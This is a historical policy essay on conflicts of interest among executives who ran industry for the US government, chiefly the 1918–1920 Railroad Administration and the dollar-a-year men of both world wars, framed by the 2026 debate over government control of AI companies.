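# Conflicts of interest when private executives manage government-controlled industry

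## Conflicts of interest when the government runs an industry

An official has a conflict of interest when a private stake could affect how he or she carries out a public duty. Many such conflicts are easy to manage, because an official who owns shares in one firm can leave that firm's business to a colleague. They are much harder to avoid when a government takes over or directs a whole industry. The government needs people who know how to run the railroads or the steel mills, and most of them are executives of the companies concerned. These executives draw salaries from their companies, own shares in them and often expect to return.

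The United States faced this problem in December 1917, when President Woodrow Wilson seized the railroads for the First World War. At the time, 2,905 companies owned or controlled the system and employed about 1.7 million people (McAdoo, *Report to the President*, 1918). Wilson appointed William G. McAdoo as Director General of Railroads. McAdoo understood that the government could not direct such a workforce by itself. He filled the supervisory posts with experienced railroad managers (Financial History, 2024).

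Franklin Roosevelt did much the same in 1940 when he chose Edward Stettinius, the board chairman of United States Steel, to take charge of raw materials for defense. Stettinius's staff included the chairman of Air Reduction Company and the president of a bearings manufacturer, according to Time's *Draft on Business*. Roosevelt could have looked outside industry, but *Laying Administrative Foundations*, a chapter of an official history of the war effort, observes that the country had very few leaders of national stature whom the public saw as standing above the interests of their own group.

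Artificial intelligence has revived the debate over government control of industry. In June 2026, Adam Thierer argued against such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership of the AI industry in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. If the US government took over or directed an advanced AI developer (here called a federal AI lab), it would need managers who understood the technology, and many of the obvious candidates would have a stake in an AI company.

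### Degrees of government control

"Taking over an industry" can mean several things, and the conflict differs from one to the next.

Government control is most complete when the government seizes property and operates it. McAdoo's agency, the Railroad Administration, ran the railroads, made compensation agreements with their owners and returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. Each major railroad or group of smaller ones had a federal manager, who was usually an officer of the company that owned it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration*. He acted for the government, whose decisions sometimes helped his company's competitors. For example, the Administration opened the Pennsylvania Railroad's New York terminal to trains of the Baltimore and Ohio and the Lehigh Valley, according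 to the economist Frank Haigh Dixon's 1922 history, *Railroads and Government*.

The government's standard contract paid each company a sum based on its average past earnings, regardless of the traffic it carried under federal control, so sharing the terminal did not necessarily cost the Pennsylvania anything at the time. But the arrangement outlasted federal control, and rival trains were still using the terminal when Dixon wrote. A federal manager who wanted to protect his company's interests would have had more reason to worry about the years after the war than about the war itself.

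When the government seizes a company, it may keep the existing managers. In June 1941 Roosevelt authorized the Army to take over the North American aviation plant to keep defense production going. Under a later presidential order, the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, the government took possession of railroads because of labor disturbances. A government that only wants to end a strike has little reason to replace the management. It can tell the company's executives to keep running the business on its behalf as operating managers.

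A government can also leave companies in private hands and tell them whose orders to fill first. This was the chief operating power of the Office of Production Management, which Roosevelt created in January 1941. The office ran no factories, and the power to sign defense contracts stayed with the War and Navy Departments and a few other agencies. An order of March 1941, for example, required aluminum producers to serve defense customers first and set the sequence for the rest. Makers of metalworking equipment received a higher rating than makers of farm machinery. The companies kept their own managers and profits, but an official in Washington could affect those profits by moving a product up or down the priority list.

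The government can also hire a company to run a public plant. *17.601 Definition*, part of the federal procurement rules, defines a "management and operating contract" as an agreement under which a contractor operates a research, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls. This wording could cover a lab whose buildings and computers the government does not own. But the establishment must also work wholly or mainly on the agency's own programs, so an AI company with a large commercial business might not fit.

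According to American Affairs, during the Second World War the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, paid for factories, kept title to them and leased them to private operators, who could buy them after the war. An operator with an option to buy has a reason to want a plant that suits its peacetime business, and that may not be the plant the government needs most.

A shareholding is the loosest form of control. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). He spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting a five percent stake in each leading company for US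 sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). A five percent stake would give the government a conflict of interest, because it would profit from companies that it also regulates. It would not by itself turn the companies' executives into public officials.

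The railroad managers of 1918 operated seized property, so their record is evidence about whether an executive can run his own company's property for the government and put public needs ahead of the company's. Most dollar-a-year men, executives who served the government for a nominal dollar and usually stayed on their companies' payrolls, sat on government boards that directed private firms. Their record is evidence about whether an executive can divide materials and orders fairly among companies when one of those companies pays him.

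Evidence about how federal managers behaved does not show how dollar-a-year men behaved, or vice versa. An AI executive could end up in either position, running a former employer's lab after a seizure, like a federal manager, or sitting on a board that decides which labs get scarce computer chips, like a dollar-a-year man.

### Four sources of conflict

The most familiar conflicts come from an official's current financial ties to a company. The value of the official's shares depends on how well the company does, and a salary from the company depends on its goodwill. Time wrote of dollar-a-year men who took a symbolic dollar from the government while "still drawing industry's thousands."

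An executive who has given up both may still expect to return. Dixon observed in 1922 that the men who had run the railroads for the government were active in railroad affairs again. He also thought they had served the public faithfully, so expecting to return is a reason for concern but does not prove bias.

An executive on loan to the government can also give his company an unfair advantage by learning its rivals' secrets, even if every decision he makes in office is fair. The Office of Production Management was responsible for judging whether existing factories were adequate for defense. An executive on loan there could have learned how much a competitor was able to produce, and his company could have benefited from that knowledge when he returned.

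Habits of thought formed in an industry can also bias an executive's judgment. In March 1942 the London *Economist* wrote of British businessmen in government posts that a man who has spent his life in a trade will, when faced with a painful necessity, "see the pain more clearly than the necessity." Time's *U.S. At War* repeated the remark because American critics had the same complaint about dollar-a-year men. A year earlier, critics had accused industrialists in the Office of Production Management of holding back new production capacity for fear that industry would have too much later.

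That accusation also shows how hard it is to tell the sources apart. Fear of overcapacity might be a sincere judgment based on years in business or a wish to protect future profits, and the decision looks the same either way. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since taking away an executive's shares will not change a sincere belief.

Some of these pressures involve no money, so this report uses the wider term "divided loyalty" to mean owing allegiance to both the government and a company, whether or not the person gains financially.

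### What the safeguards can reach

Governments have several standard safeguards, and none of them deals with all four sources.

Severance means giving up company posts before managing the industry for the government. McAdoo required it of his regional directors, federal managers and general managers, arguing that "no man can serve two masters." Severance ends the executive's company salary and the company's authority over him. He keeps his shares unless the rule also covers them, and he may still hope to get his old job back.

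The socialist writer Irving Howe made this point in 1942 against the Truman Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the defense program. According to Glotzer (1942), another socialist critic, the committee wanted the government to pay dollar-a-year men itself and have them cut their financial ties to their companies. Howe (1942) replied with the committee's own findings that the men would still "naturally expect to be employed" by the same companies in the future and "subconsciously reflect" the opinions they had formed there. Howe was hostile to big business, but his objection applies to any rule that changes only an official's current employment.

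Divestiture, which means selling or giving up a financial holding that creates a conflict, is the most thorough remedy for conflicts arising from shares, but it does little about other kinds of conflict. An executive who sells his stock can also receive new stock if he later returns to the company.

Recusal means staying out of a decision that affects one's own interests. It can address conflicts created by shares, salary and the hope of returning to an employer, provided that the decision concerns one company and somebody else can make it. An official on a priorities board can leave the room when his employer's request comes up, and if he leaves before the papers are handed out, he does not see a rival's figures either. Recusal helps much less when the board is setting rules for all aluminum producers. It would have been almost useless for a federal manager, because nearly all his work concerned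 his old company's property.

Disclosure means telling the government or the public what interests an official has. The interests remain, but other people can take them into account when they weigh the official's advice. Disclosure works best for things an official can list, such as shares, a salary or a firm promise of a job. An unspoken hope of returning is harder to disclose. So is a habit of mind, although a career history gives some clue to it.

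A waiver is official permission to take part in a matter despite a financial conflict. Unlike the other safeguards, it leaves the conflict in place. Any protection comes from the judgment of the person who grants the waiver and from any conditions, such as requiring the official to sell some holdings or stay out of certain contracts. A waiver applies to financial interests and doesn't address rivals' secrets or habits of thought.

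Those last two sources need other remedies. Confidentiality rules and limits on access can at least partly protect rivals' information. Roosevelt's approach to habits of thought was to divide power. He put William Knudsen, from the automobile industry, and the labor leader Sidney Hillman in charge of the Office of Production Management, and had the Secretaries of War and the Navy help set its policy. His motives were partly political, since industry and labor were competing to control the defense program. *Laying Administrative Foundations* concludes that the partnership worked much better than its critics had predicted, though it is an official history.

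### Four rules for executives in government

The United States has used four rules for such executives, each relying on a different mix of these safeguards.

The strictest way to prevent conflicts of interest among executives who manage industry for the government is to make them leave their companies, as the Railroad Administration did from 1918 to 1920. At the other end, the government has let executives stay on company payrolls, both as dollar-a-year men and as without-compensation employees (WOCs), who receive no federal salary and may keep a private one. It has also left executives in their company jobs under federal orders or contracts, while the government decides what the business should do. Present law handles conflicts case by case. Officials must generally stay out of matters that affect their own finances unless they obtain a waiver. Looser rules apply to special government employees,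 temporary officials whom the government expects to serve at most 130 days in a year.

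## Making managers leave their companies: the Railroad Administration, 1918–1920

Railroad managers at first kept their positions with their companies. Wilson's proclamation of December 26, 1917 let McAdoo work through the companies' boards, officers and employees for as long as he wished. Until he ordered otherwise, they would keep running the lines as usual and in their companies' names. McAdoo ended this arrangement in stages over the next five months, through orders and announcements collected in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919).

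### From company officers to federal managers

In his first general order, McAdoo told company officers to continue in their jobs, under the same superiors and on the same terms of employment. The order also required these officers, whom the companies still employed, to run the railroads as one national system and to put national needs above "any actual or supposed corporate advantage."

Railroad executives had tried something similar in April 1917, when nearly 700 of them pledged to merge their competitive activities for the war. A board of five executives coordinated the lines from Washington, but each railroad kept its own customers and, as far as it could, its own traffic. The board did not order the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities until November 24. When Wilson took over the railroads, he praised the executives' zeal and explained that unified operation would shift earnings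 from some railroads to others, and that the executives had no power to compensate the losers. The antitrust statutes and the ban on pooling earnings still applied and also discouraged cooperation, so divided loyalty explains only part of the failure.

On January 18, 1918, McAdoo divided the country into three regions and put a serving railroad president in charge of each. Alfred H. Smith of the New York Central took the East, Charles H. Markham of the Illinois Central took the South, and R. H. Aishton of the Chicago & North Western took the West. The appointment gave Smith authority over the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of his company's main competitors.

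McAdoo's early safeguards dealt with money. On January 28 he barred the companies from using operating revenue to pay lobbyists, influence elections or hire lawyers except for necessary legal work. At the end of March he warned that the government might stop paying officers it did not need to operate the railroads. His examples included company lawyers, many of whom were then working on the companies' contracts with the government. Because their salaries counted as operating expenses, the government was in effect paying lawyers to negotiate against it. The companies could keep such officers at their own expense.

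The Administration's top officials were the first to leave their companies. According to *PRR Chronology 1918* (2004), a dated record of the Pennsylvania Railroad's affairs, McAdoo announced on March 10 that all of his staff had resigned their posts with individual railroads. Three days later Robert S. Lovett, a former chairman of the Union Pacific, left the New York Central's board as he took over the Administration's new Division of Capital Expenditures. On April 1 the Administration decided that officials at the regional level and above should work for it alone.

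The presidents of individual railroads lasted a little longer. On March 28 McAdoo ordered that each company's president would be its principal executive in operating matters, subject to McAdoo's authority. He then removed them. On May 20 his deputy, Walker D. Hines, summoned Samuel Rea of the Pennsylvania and Daniel Willard of the Baltimore and Ohio and told them that no company president would take part in federal operation. Rea protested that the existing managements had already worked the lines well beyond their 1916 or 1917 capacity.

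Rea had sat on the board of executives in 1917, and Willard had been its link to the government's Council of National Defense, so the new policy set aside two men with unusual experience of coordinating the railroads. McAdoo may have had a motive besides concern about divided loyalty. In his memoirs he accused some presidents, including Julius Kruttschnitt of the Southern Pacific, of insubordination and of sabotaging his efforts. If presidents would not obey him, he had reason to replace them whatever their financial interests.

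The policy barred managers from serving as company presidents, but a president who gave up that office could still run the railroad. The newspaper report *Rail Presidents Removed* noted that McAdoo might name many of the presidents to manage their own lines for the government.

McAdoo published the severance rule the next day, May 21, 1918, in an announcement headed "Appointment of Federal Managers." A federal manager would take charge of each railroad and answer to a regional director instead of the company's board. Federal managers and regional directors would both have to "sever their official relations with the particular companies" and represent only the Railroad Administration.

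The bulletin prints this text among McAdoo's public announcements, separately from his numbered general orders. He based his authority on the act of Congress and the presidential proclamations that made him responsible for operating the railroads. The severance rule was his own administrative policy, so he could presumably have changed it without returning to Congress.

McAdoo explained the policy more fully to Wilson in September, by which time it also covered general managers, who ran smaller divisions. The argument that no man can serve two masters applied to the companies as well as to the government. The companies' owners and creditors had legitimate interests, and the terms of federal control were still under negotiation, so an officer who ran a railroad for the government while representing its owners would have been on both sides of the negotiations. After the separation, the corporate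 officers were free to protect the owners, and the managers owed the government "undivided responsibility and allegiance."

Separating the two organizations took some time. At the Pennsylvania, Elisha Lee became federal manager of the eastern lines on June 1 and resigned his company posts on June 12, effective June 1. Ralph Peters gave up the presidency of the Long Island Rail Road to become its federal manager. The Pennsylvania's board appointed a committee to decide which officers and functions would pass to the government, and the company kept about 189 corporate employees, according to *PRR Chronology 1918*.

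### What the rule covered

The rule ended a manager's service as an officer or director. McAdoo did not mention shares, company pensions or promises of re-employment in the announcement or in his September explanation. As worded, the rule allowed a federal manager to resign from his railroad and keep all his stock in it while running it for the government.

The announcement may even have strengthened managers' expectation of returning to their companies. McAdoo wanted to choose each federal manager from the operating officers of the same railroad, who already knew its employees and conditions. He also promised to preserve each railroad's identity as far as the emergency allowed. He did this partly to reassure officers that their railroad careers "will not be narrowed, but, if anything, will be broadened." This was a sensible way to keep good managers, but it also implied that their futures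 lay in an industry the government would hand back to its owners.

The Administration applied the rule unevenly in Washington. McAdoo's senior staff had resigned their company posts by March, as Lovett's case shows, but the Administration also borrowed people from the railroads. On April 3 McAdoo announced that Angus D. McDonald, vice president and comptroller of the Southern Pacific, was coming to Washington on temporary assignment as acting treasurer, but he did not mention McDonald resigning from the railroad.

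In March, McAdoo had also approved a plan to bring in purchasing officers from three leading railroads to advise on purchases worth $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Under the plan, separate regional committees of purchasing agents would receive monthly figures on what every railroad paid for its supplies. An agent who later returned to his company would have taken that knowledge with him.

Henry Walters, who had been in charge of standardizing locomotives, asked to be released from constant attendance in Washington but remained an adviser. McAdoo praised his services but did not say whether Walters had given up any company positions. The severance rule as McAdoo stated it applied to regional directors, federal managers and general managers, so it would not have covered someone who was only an adviser.

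Two appointments in July 1918 show how much depended on the individual case. In one, McAdoo put Charles N. Rambo in charge of the Administration's insurance section and announced that Rambo would resign from his position at an insurance company that the railroads had organized to insure themselves.

The week before, McAdoo had made M. J. Sanders federal manager of a new barge service on the Mississippi and Black Warrior rivers. The announcement described Sanders as a current director of the Louisiana Southern Railway and the Lake Borgne Canal Company and contained no promise that he would resign from either. One possible barge route ran through Lake Borgne and its connecting canals. The rule McAdoo described in September would have required Sanders to leave the railway's board but not the canal company's, because it concerned only railroad corporations.

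### Pay

The Railroad Administration paid its managers substantial salaries to replace the ones from their companies. Had the government offered only token salaries, it would have been hard to demand that managers cut their company ties. Regional directors received the most, at $40,000 to $50,000 a year, though private railroads had paid their officers as much as $100,000. McAdoo, who took no salary as Director General, conceded that many of his officials were earning substantially less than before. He defended the size of the salaries, saying junior officers needed to see that promotion was still worth working for.

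McAdoo also claimed to have reduced the number of senior officers by 400. His own figures, which cover everyone who earned at least $5,000 a year, do not support this.

| | Officers | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Private control | 2,325 | $21,320,187 |
| Federal control: individual railroads | 1,925 | $15,062,998 |
| Federal control: regional and central offices | 136 | $1,642,300 |
| Federal control: total | 2,061 | $16,705,298 |

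The reduction of 400 leaves out the 136 officials in the new regional and central offices. With them included, the number of officers fell by 264, or about 11 percent. McAdoo did include their pay in the salary total, so his claimed saving of $4,614,889 a year agrees with the table. Average pay fell from about $9,170 to about $8,105, which accounts for nearly half of the saving.

Even the smaller reduction, of 264, includes men who still had jobs but had left the government's count because the companies were paying them. Some officers had chosen to stay with the companies, and McAdoo had moved the general counsel of various railroads from the operating payroll to the companies' own.

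### How a fixed rent changed the managers' incentives

The government's guaranteed payments to the railroads gave a federal manager who still owned shares in his old company much less reason to send traffic its way. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918), passed in March, authorized the President to guarantee each railroad a yearly sum no greater than its average annual operating income for the three years that ended on June 30, 1917. Operating income meant revenue from running the railroad minus operating expenses and taxes, with an adjustment for rents on shared equipment and facilities. Any income above the guaranteed amount belonged to the United States.

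Suppose a railroad had averaged $10 million a year in earnings during the base period. If it earned $14 million under federal control, the owners received $10 million and the government kept $4 million. If the manager sent half of its trains over a competitor's tracks and the railroad earned only $6 million, the owners still received $10 million and the government made up the difference. A manager who held shares in his old railroad would therefore earn no more from them by favoring it over its competitors, at least while federal control lasted.

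This also dealt with the problem Wilson had identified in the voluntary scheme of 1917, under which railroads lost money when they gave up traffic for the common good.

Owners still disputed the rent, complaining that the base period was short and included the lean year of 1914–15. The two sides did not finish the standard contract until late October 1918, and many railroads never signed one. A company that refused could take 90 percent of its estimated compensation, put its claim for the rest before three referees, and then appeal to the Court of Claims. But these disputes were about past earnings, so a manager could not improve his old company's case by giving it more traffic in 1918.

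The arrangement did not protect every railroad. At the end of June the Administration kept 553 railroads and gave up control of about 1,300 short lines, most of which served particular factories and industries. The short lines depended on the larger systems for connections, so federal managers' routing decisions could directly affect their income. In October McAdoo approved a contract that guaranteed the short lines their previous average amount of competitive traffic, whereas the larger companies had a guaranteed income.

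### Motives that the rent left in place

Ordinary repairs were an operating expense, so under a fixed rent the government paid for them while the company kept the improved track. A manager who favored his old company had a reason to spend generously on maintenance. To limit this, the standard contract tied maintenance to average spending in 1915–1917, with allowances for changes in wages, prices and use. Rapidly rising prices made the comparison difficult, and the dispute over upkeep continued after the contract was written.

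The incentives for new construction were different, because the company usually had to pay for additions to its property. A manager loyal to his company would prefer a yard it could use after the war to a terminal its competitors would share. McAdoo complained in December 1918 that it was often impossible to get the companies to agree to terminal improvements that had to disregard the interests of individual railroads.

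He dealt with this conflict by taking the larger decisions away from the manager. From March 1918, the Director General had to approve projects that added more than $25,000 to a company's capital account. From January 1, 1919, stricter limits required the regional director to approve projects of $1,000 or more and Lovett's division to approve those above $10,000, except in emergencies and some urgent cases. A conflict remained in Lovett's division, which could review projects of the Union Pacific, where he had been chairman.

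The federal manager still made smaller decisions. When a factory wanted a spur track, for example, he judged whether the expected traffic justified paying for the section nearest the main line. A generous decision could win a customer who would still be using the railroad after government control ended.

Worries also remained that passengers and shippers who got used to a competing route might not come back after the war. This was one of the Pennsylvania's grievances against Smith.

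### The Pennsylvania's complaint

*PRR Chronology 1918* reports that Smith chose most of his subordinates from the New York Central and that the Pennsylvania deeply resented taking orders from them. He and McAdoo sent western traffic over the New York Central to avoid the congested Pittsburgh district. The New York Central kept its best-known passenger train, the 20th Century Limited, while the Pennsylvania lost the Broadway Limited and other trains. The Broadway never regained its prewar standing against the 20th Century. For these events the chronology draws on Hines's later history of federal control and on McAdoo's memoirs, but it is a record of the Pennsylvania's affairs and gives more room to the company's grievances than to Smith's reasons.

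The official explanation for the routing is a good one, and someone with no connection to either railroad might well have made the same choice. McAdoo told Wilson that he wanted fast through traffic between Chicago and the East, both freight and passengers, to use the more northerly lines so that the lines around Pittsburgh would be free for the enormous traffic that began there. At the start of 1918 the eastern railroads had about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal, and a blizzard in late January immobilized 7,930 freight cars on the Pennsylvania alone.

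Smith became regional director in January, but the New York Central did not elect his successor as president until June 1. McAdoo was still defending the northern routes three months later, in September, so Smith's departure from the company evidently did not reverse the policy. The timing does not show whether the routing was right on its merits or Smith's outlook had stayed the same after he changed employers.

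Another quarrel arose more from habits of thought than from money. In March Smith told the Pennsylvania's general superintendents that their officers spent too little time on the line and relied too heavily on written reports. Rea answered angrily that these men had responsibilities as large as those of general managers on smaller railroads. A superintendent on Smith's New York Central mainly supervised train movements and had little administrative authority, while his counterpart on the Pennsylvania had many other duties. Smith may have been judging a competitor by the only system he knew well, and giving up his presidency would not have corrected that.

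On June 1 McAdoo put the Pennsylvania's lines east of Pittsburgh under Markham, whose own railroad, the Illinois Central, was not a rival of the Pennsylvania. This dealt with the complaint more directly than Smith's departure from the New York Central could. But the Pennsylvania's western lines stayed under Smith, and the company now complained that the boundary had cut its system in two and turned it into a mainly local railroad.

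Smith's part in planning a new Cleveland station raised a longer-term conflict of interest. In late May, about a week after the severance announcement, he chaired a meeting of railroads and presented a local developer's proposal for a union terminal on the city's Public Square. A station would outlast federal control by decades, and the New York Central was among the railroads with an interest in its location. A committee of engineers endorsed the site in August. This does not show that Smith acted improperly, but a fixed rent offered no protection against conflicts of interest in this kind of decision.

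New York merchants protested when McAdoo closed the local offices of the transcontinental railroads, and railroad workers complained that their wage increase was too small. Neither group accused a federal manager of favoring his old company. The Administration did take some precautions against favoritism toward customers, such as requiring cash payment for all transportation from July 1.

Labor had some reason to doubt the neutrality of the regional directors. In March the directors had signed an agreement with the unions in which they appeared as representatives of the railroads, although they were by then supposed to be running the lines for the government. The agreement set up a board to settle disputes, with the directors and the unions each choosing four members. McAdoo gave labor a voice at headquarters by making W. S. Carter, the former president of the firemen's union, head of the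 Division of Labor.

Martorelli (2024) calls federal control over the whole period "reasonably successful, but nonetheless controversial." This describes how well the system performed, but a system can move troops and coal well and still favor some railroads over others.

### Going back to the companies

McAdoo had required managers to leave their company posts, but he described the weakness of this rule in a letter on December 11, 1918, a month after the armistice. He was writing to Representative T. W. Sims, who chaired the House committee responsible for railroads. The law allowed federal control to continue for only 21 months after peace. McAdoo warned that as that date approached, officers and employees would think more and more about how the change of management would affect them. He wrote that it was "against human nature" to expect complete attention to duty in such conditions.

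McAdoo said this to persuade Congress to extend federal control to five years, but his point does not depend on the extension. The hope of returning to an old company influences a manager more as the date of return gets closer. The extension would have postponed the problem and perhaps weakened it, since some managers would have retired or settled into government service. Hines, who had been chairman of the Santa Fe before he joined the Administration, succeeded McAdoo in January 1919 and also asked for five years, but Congress refused.

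Several regional directors did return to their railroads. *PRR Chronology 1918* describes Smith as "loaned" to the Administration when William Kissam Vanderbilt Jr. replaced him at the New York Central, and Smith later became its president again. Markham again became president of the Illinois Central, as did Hale Holden, who had directed the Central Western region, at the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy.

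These careers show that severance in 1918 was often temporary, though they do not prove that the men had favored their companies. A manager's reward could also come from a company other than his old one. Carl R. Gray, who ran the Division of Operation in Washington, came from the Western Maryland and became president of the much larger Union Pacific in 1920. An official with prospects like his had reason to impress the whole industry, and a rule about his former employer would not have removed that incentive.

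## Letting executives stay on company payrolls: dollar-a-year men in two world wars

In January 1941, less than 23 years after McAdoo made railroad managers leave their companies, the government's main defense agency took the opposite approach. John D. Biggers, the new director of production at the Office of Production Management, had written to his superiors that he still had a relationship with the Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946), they decided that the staff could keep their ties to their companies and go on receiving company pay, because they believed the office could not otherwise get the people it needed. All four of the office's leaders, including the labor leader Sidney Hillman, attended the meeting.

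### The case for company pay

The most practical argument for letting executives stay on company payrolls was that defense agencies could not match their salaries. McAdoo could afford large salaries because the railroads he controlled earned revenue, but a defense agency had only the money Congress gave it. In 1941 even a Cabinet secretary earned just $15,000 a year. Some executives would have taken a large pay cut out of patriotism, but the government needed hundreds of them.

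The jobs were also insecure. The Office of Production Management lasted just over a year, and its predecessor, the National Defense Advisory Commission, lost most of its work within a year. An executive who resigned from his company to join either agency might soon have had no employer. A federal railroad manager in 1918 took a smaller risk, since he usually went on running the railroad he had resigned from.

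The government also needed to act quickly. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, describes soldiers on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 using broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks. The government wanted people who already knew which factories could make rifles and tanks. When the War Production Board replaced the Office of Production Management in January 1942, the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, kept most of the existing staff. *Defensive War*, another part of the official history of the war effort, explains that he feared losing momentum while new men learned the work.

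Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued more broadly, in a remark Gropman quotes, that a capitalist country preparing for war has "got to let business make money out of the process." This is a better argument for profitable contracts than for letting officials keep their company salaries. The government could pay a company generously for tanks and still insist that the official who ordered them work only for the government.

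The Senate Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry (1936), a critic of the arms industry, studied the War Department's plans for controlling the economy in a future war. It concluded that men trained in industry would have to run the control agencies. It expected that the agencies would not use their full powers against profiteering, partly because these men would presumably sympathize with industry's arguments.

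The committee also warned that industry would have an advantage in negotiations because it had better information than the government. Hiring an executive could reduce this disadvantage, but only if he used his knowledge on the government's behalf, and the executives who know an industry best usually have the most at stake in it.

### Industry committees and the Lever Act

The dollar-a-year system grew out of an August 1916 law that created a Council of National Defense, made up of six Cabinet secretaries. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946), the law also provided for a commission of up to seven advisers with special knowledge of an industry, public utility or natural resource, or with some other qualification. The Council nominated the advisers and the President appointed them.

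In 1917 the commission recruited committees of businessmen, industry by industry, to help the Army and Navy find supplies. Elbert Gary, chairman of United States Steel, led the steel committee, and Arthur V. Davis, president of the Aluminum Company of America, led the aluminum committee. Federal law restricted the use of unpaid volunteers, so the government paid many of the businessmen who joined it a dollar a year.

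The government sometimes gained from these contacts. In March 1917 copper producers agreed to sell the Army and Navy 45 million pounds of copper at about half the market price. But the committees advised the government on purchases from their own members' companies, and they could arrange high prices as well as low ones.

Congress responded in August 1917 with section 3 of the Lever Act, a law mainly about food and fuel. The section applied to anyone working for the government as an official or adviser, paid or unpaid. Such a person could not help award a contract to a company in which he was an officer or shareholder, or try to persuade a government buyer to do so. If he or his committee wanted to make a recommendation about such a contract to a government board, he first had to disclose his interest in writing. Deliberate violations carried a fine of up to $10,000 and up to five years in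 prison.

The law required disclosure and recusal, under threat of criminal penalties, but it did not require anyone to sell shares or give up a company salary. It made ordinary business legally dangerous for committees whose members were themselves the suppliers, and the government dissolved those committees by the end of the year.

The United States Chamber of Commerce then helped each industry form a war service committee, which openly represented the sellers. These committees dealt with the commodity sections of the War Industries Board, the agency that coordinated war purchasing and production from July 1917. This arrangement separated buyers from sellers, but many section chiefs were themselves dollar-a-year men, and some came from the industry they now dealt with.

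Section 3 also had an important gap because it covered only contracts to supply the government, while much of the War Industries Board's influence came from setting priorities among orders. An official could help his company by moving its order for steel up the list, even if the company had no government contract.

### Charles Schwab and Bethlehem Steel

In April 1918 the government asked Charles M. Schwab, the chairman of Bethlehem Steel, one of the country's largest shipbuilders, to take charge of building merchant ships. Time later reported that Bainbridge Colby, a member of the United States Shipping Board, pleaded with Schwab to take the job, while Schwab's associate Eugene Grace urged him to refuse. Schwab accepted, and on April 16 he became director general of the Emergency Fleet Corporation, which built ships for the board. The White House gave him complete supervision of the work,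 and the newspaper report *Schwab Takes Over Building of Ships* called his powers unlimited.

Schwab kept his position at Bethlehem while serving at the Fleet Corporation, so the corporation's other officials were supposed to handle its contracts with Bethlehem.

The officials had many decisions to make about those contracts. According to Open Casebook's *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp*, the Fleet Corporation wanted to pay a lump sum for its ships in early 1918, but Bethlehem insisted that the government repay its costs and add a fixed fee. If a ship cost less than the estimate, Bethlehem would also receive half of the difference. The government's negotiators gave in because they wanted the ships quickly and did not want to be responsible for seizing the shipyards.

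Suppose the estimate for a ship was $2 million and Bethlehem built it for $1.6 million. The government would pay the $1.6 million, the fee and a bonus of $200,000. Bethlehem could earn that bonus by working efficiently or by starting with a high estimate. It also benefited whenever the government accepted a doubtful expense as part of the cost, because it got the whole expense back and its bonus fell by only half that amount. Officials who worked for Schwab therefore made decisions that affected his company's profits long after the two sides had agreed on terms.

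In 1921 a House committee heard testimony about how they had used this discretion. Colonel E. H. Abadie, a former comptroller of the Shipping Board, said there had been many serious irregularities in the government's dealings with Bethlehem. He thought officials had allowed things they would probably have refused if Schwab had not been connected with both sides. Yet he was satisfied that Schwab personally knew nothing about the irregularities. He also said his charges extended to other shipyards, so Schwab's position cannot explain all the irregularities.

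The hearings also dealt with a Bethlehem voucher for $269,543.53, which allegedly covered Schwab's personal expenses for October 1918, when he was running the government's shipbuilding. Grace testified that the payment was a normal reimbursement for what Schwab and his office had spent on company business. Bethlehem had charged $100,000 of it to its shipbuilding subsidiary. Under a contract that repaid costs, the government could end up paying a charge like this.

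The testimony did not establish that Schwab took money improperly or intervened on Bethlehem's behalf. But if Grace was right, Schwab's office was still doing a good deal of company business while he held a demanding government job.

Abadie's account also shows a weakness in recusal at the top of an agency. Schwab could leave a decision about Bethlehem to somebody else, but that person still worked for him and could favor Bethlehem to please him without being told to. Recusal would work in such a case only if the decision went to someone outside the chief's control, such as an official at another department.

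### Edward Deeds and the Hughes inquiry

Edward A. Deeds was under a stricter rule than Schwab, but an investigator judged his conduct more harshly. Deeds, a manufacturer from Dayton, Ohio, helped found the Dayton Wright Airplane Company in 1917. He left his business posts and joined the government board that planned aircraft production. In August he became an Army colonel in charge of the division that bought aircraft equipment. Dayton Wright received orders for several thousand planes.

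Aircraft production fell far behind the government's promises, and in May 1918 Wilson's administration brought in Charles Evans Hughes to investigate. Hughes was a former Supreme Court justice who had run against Wilson for president in 1916. He reported in October that Deeds had acted as a confidential adviser to H. E. Talbott, a former business associate at Dayton Wright, and had improperly given him information about the company's business with Deeds's own division. Hughes also said Deeds had supplied a misleading statement about aircraft production for publication.

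Hughes recommended a court-martial. The War Department reviewed the case and decided not to hold one, so no court ever tested his findings.

If Hughes was right, leaving Dayton Wright did not remove Deeds's conflict of interest because he was still friends with people there, and they could still ask him for help. A rule against sharing official information would have addressed the problem more directly than a rule about his company posts.

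Hughes also recommended prosecuting officers who had acted for the government in dealings with companies whose shares they owned. Section 41 of the federal criminal code already prohibited this and remained in force during the Second World War.

### Appointments and disclosure, 1940–1942

Roosevelt revived the Advisory Commission in May 1940 under the same 1916 law that Wilson had used. His seven advisers included William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, and Ralph Budd, a railroad president. Others represented labor, farmers and consumers. In theory they reported to the Council of National Defense, but the Council was inactive and they answered directly to Roosevelt.

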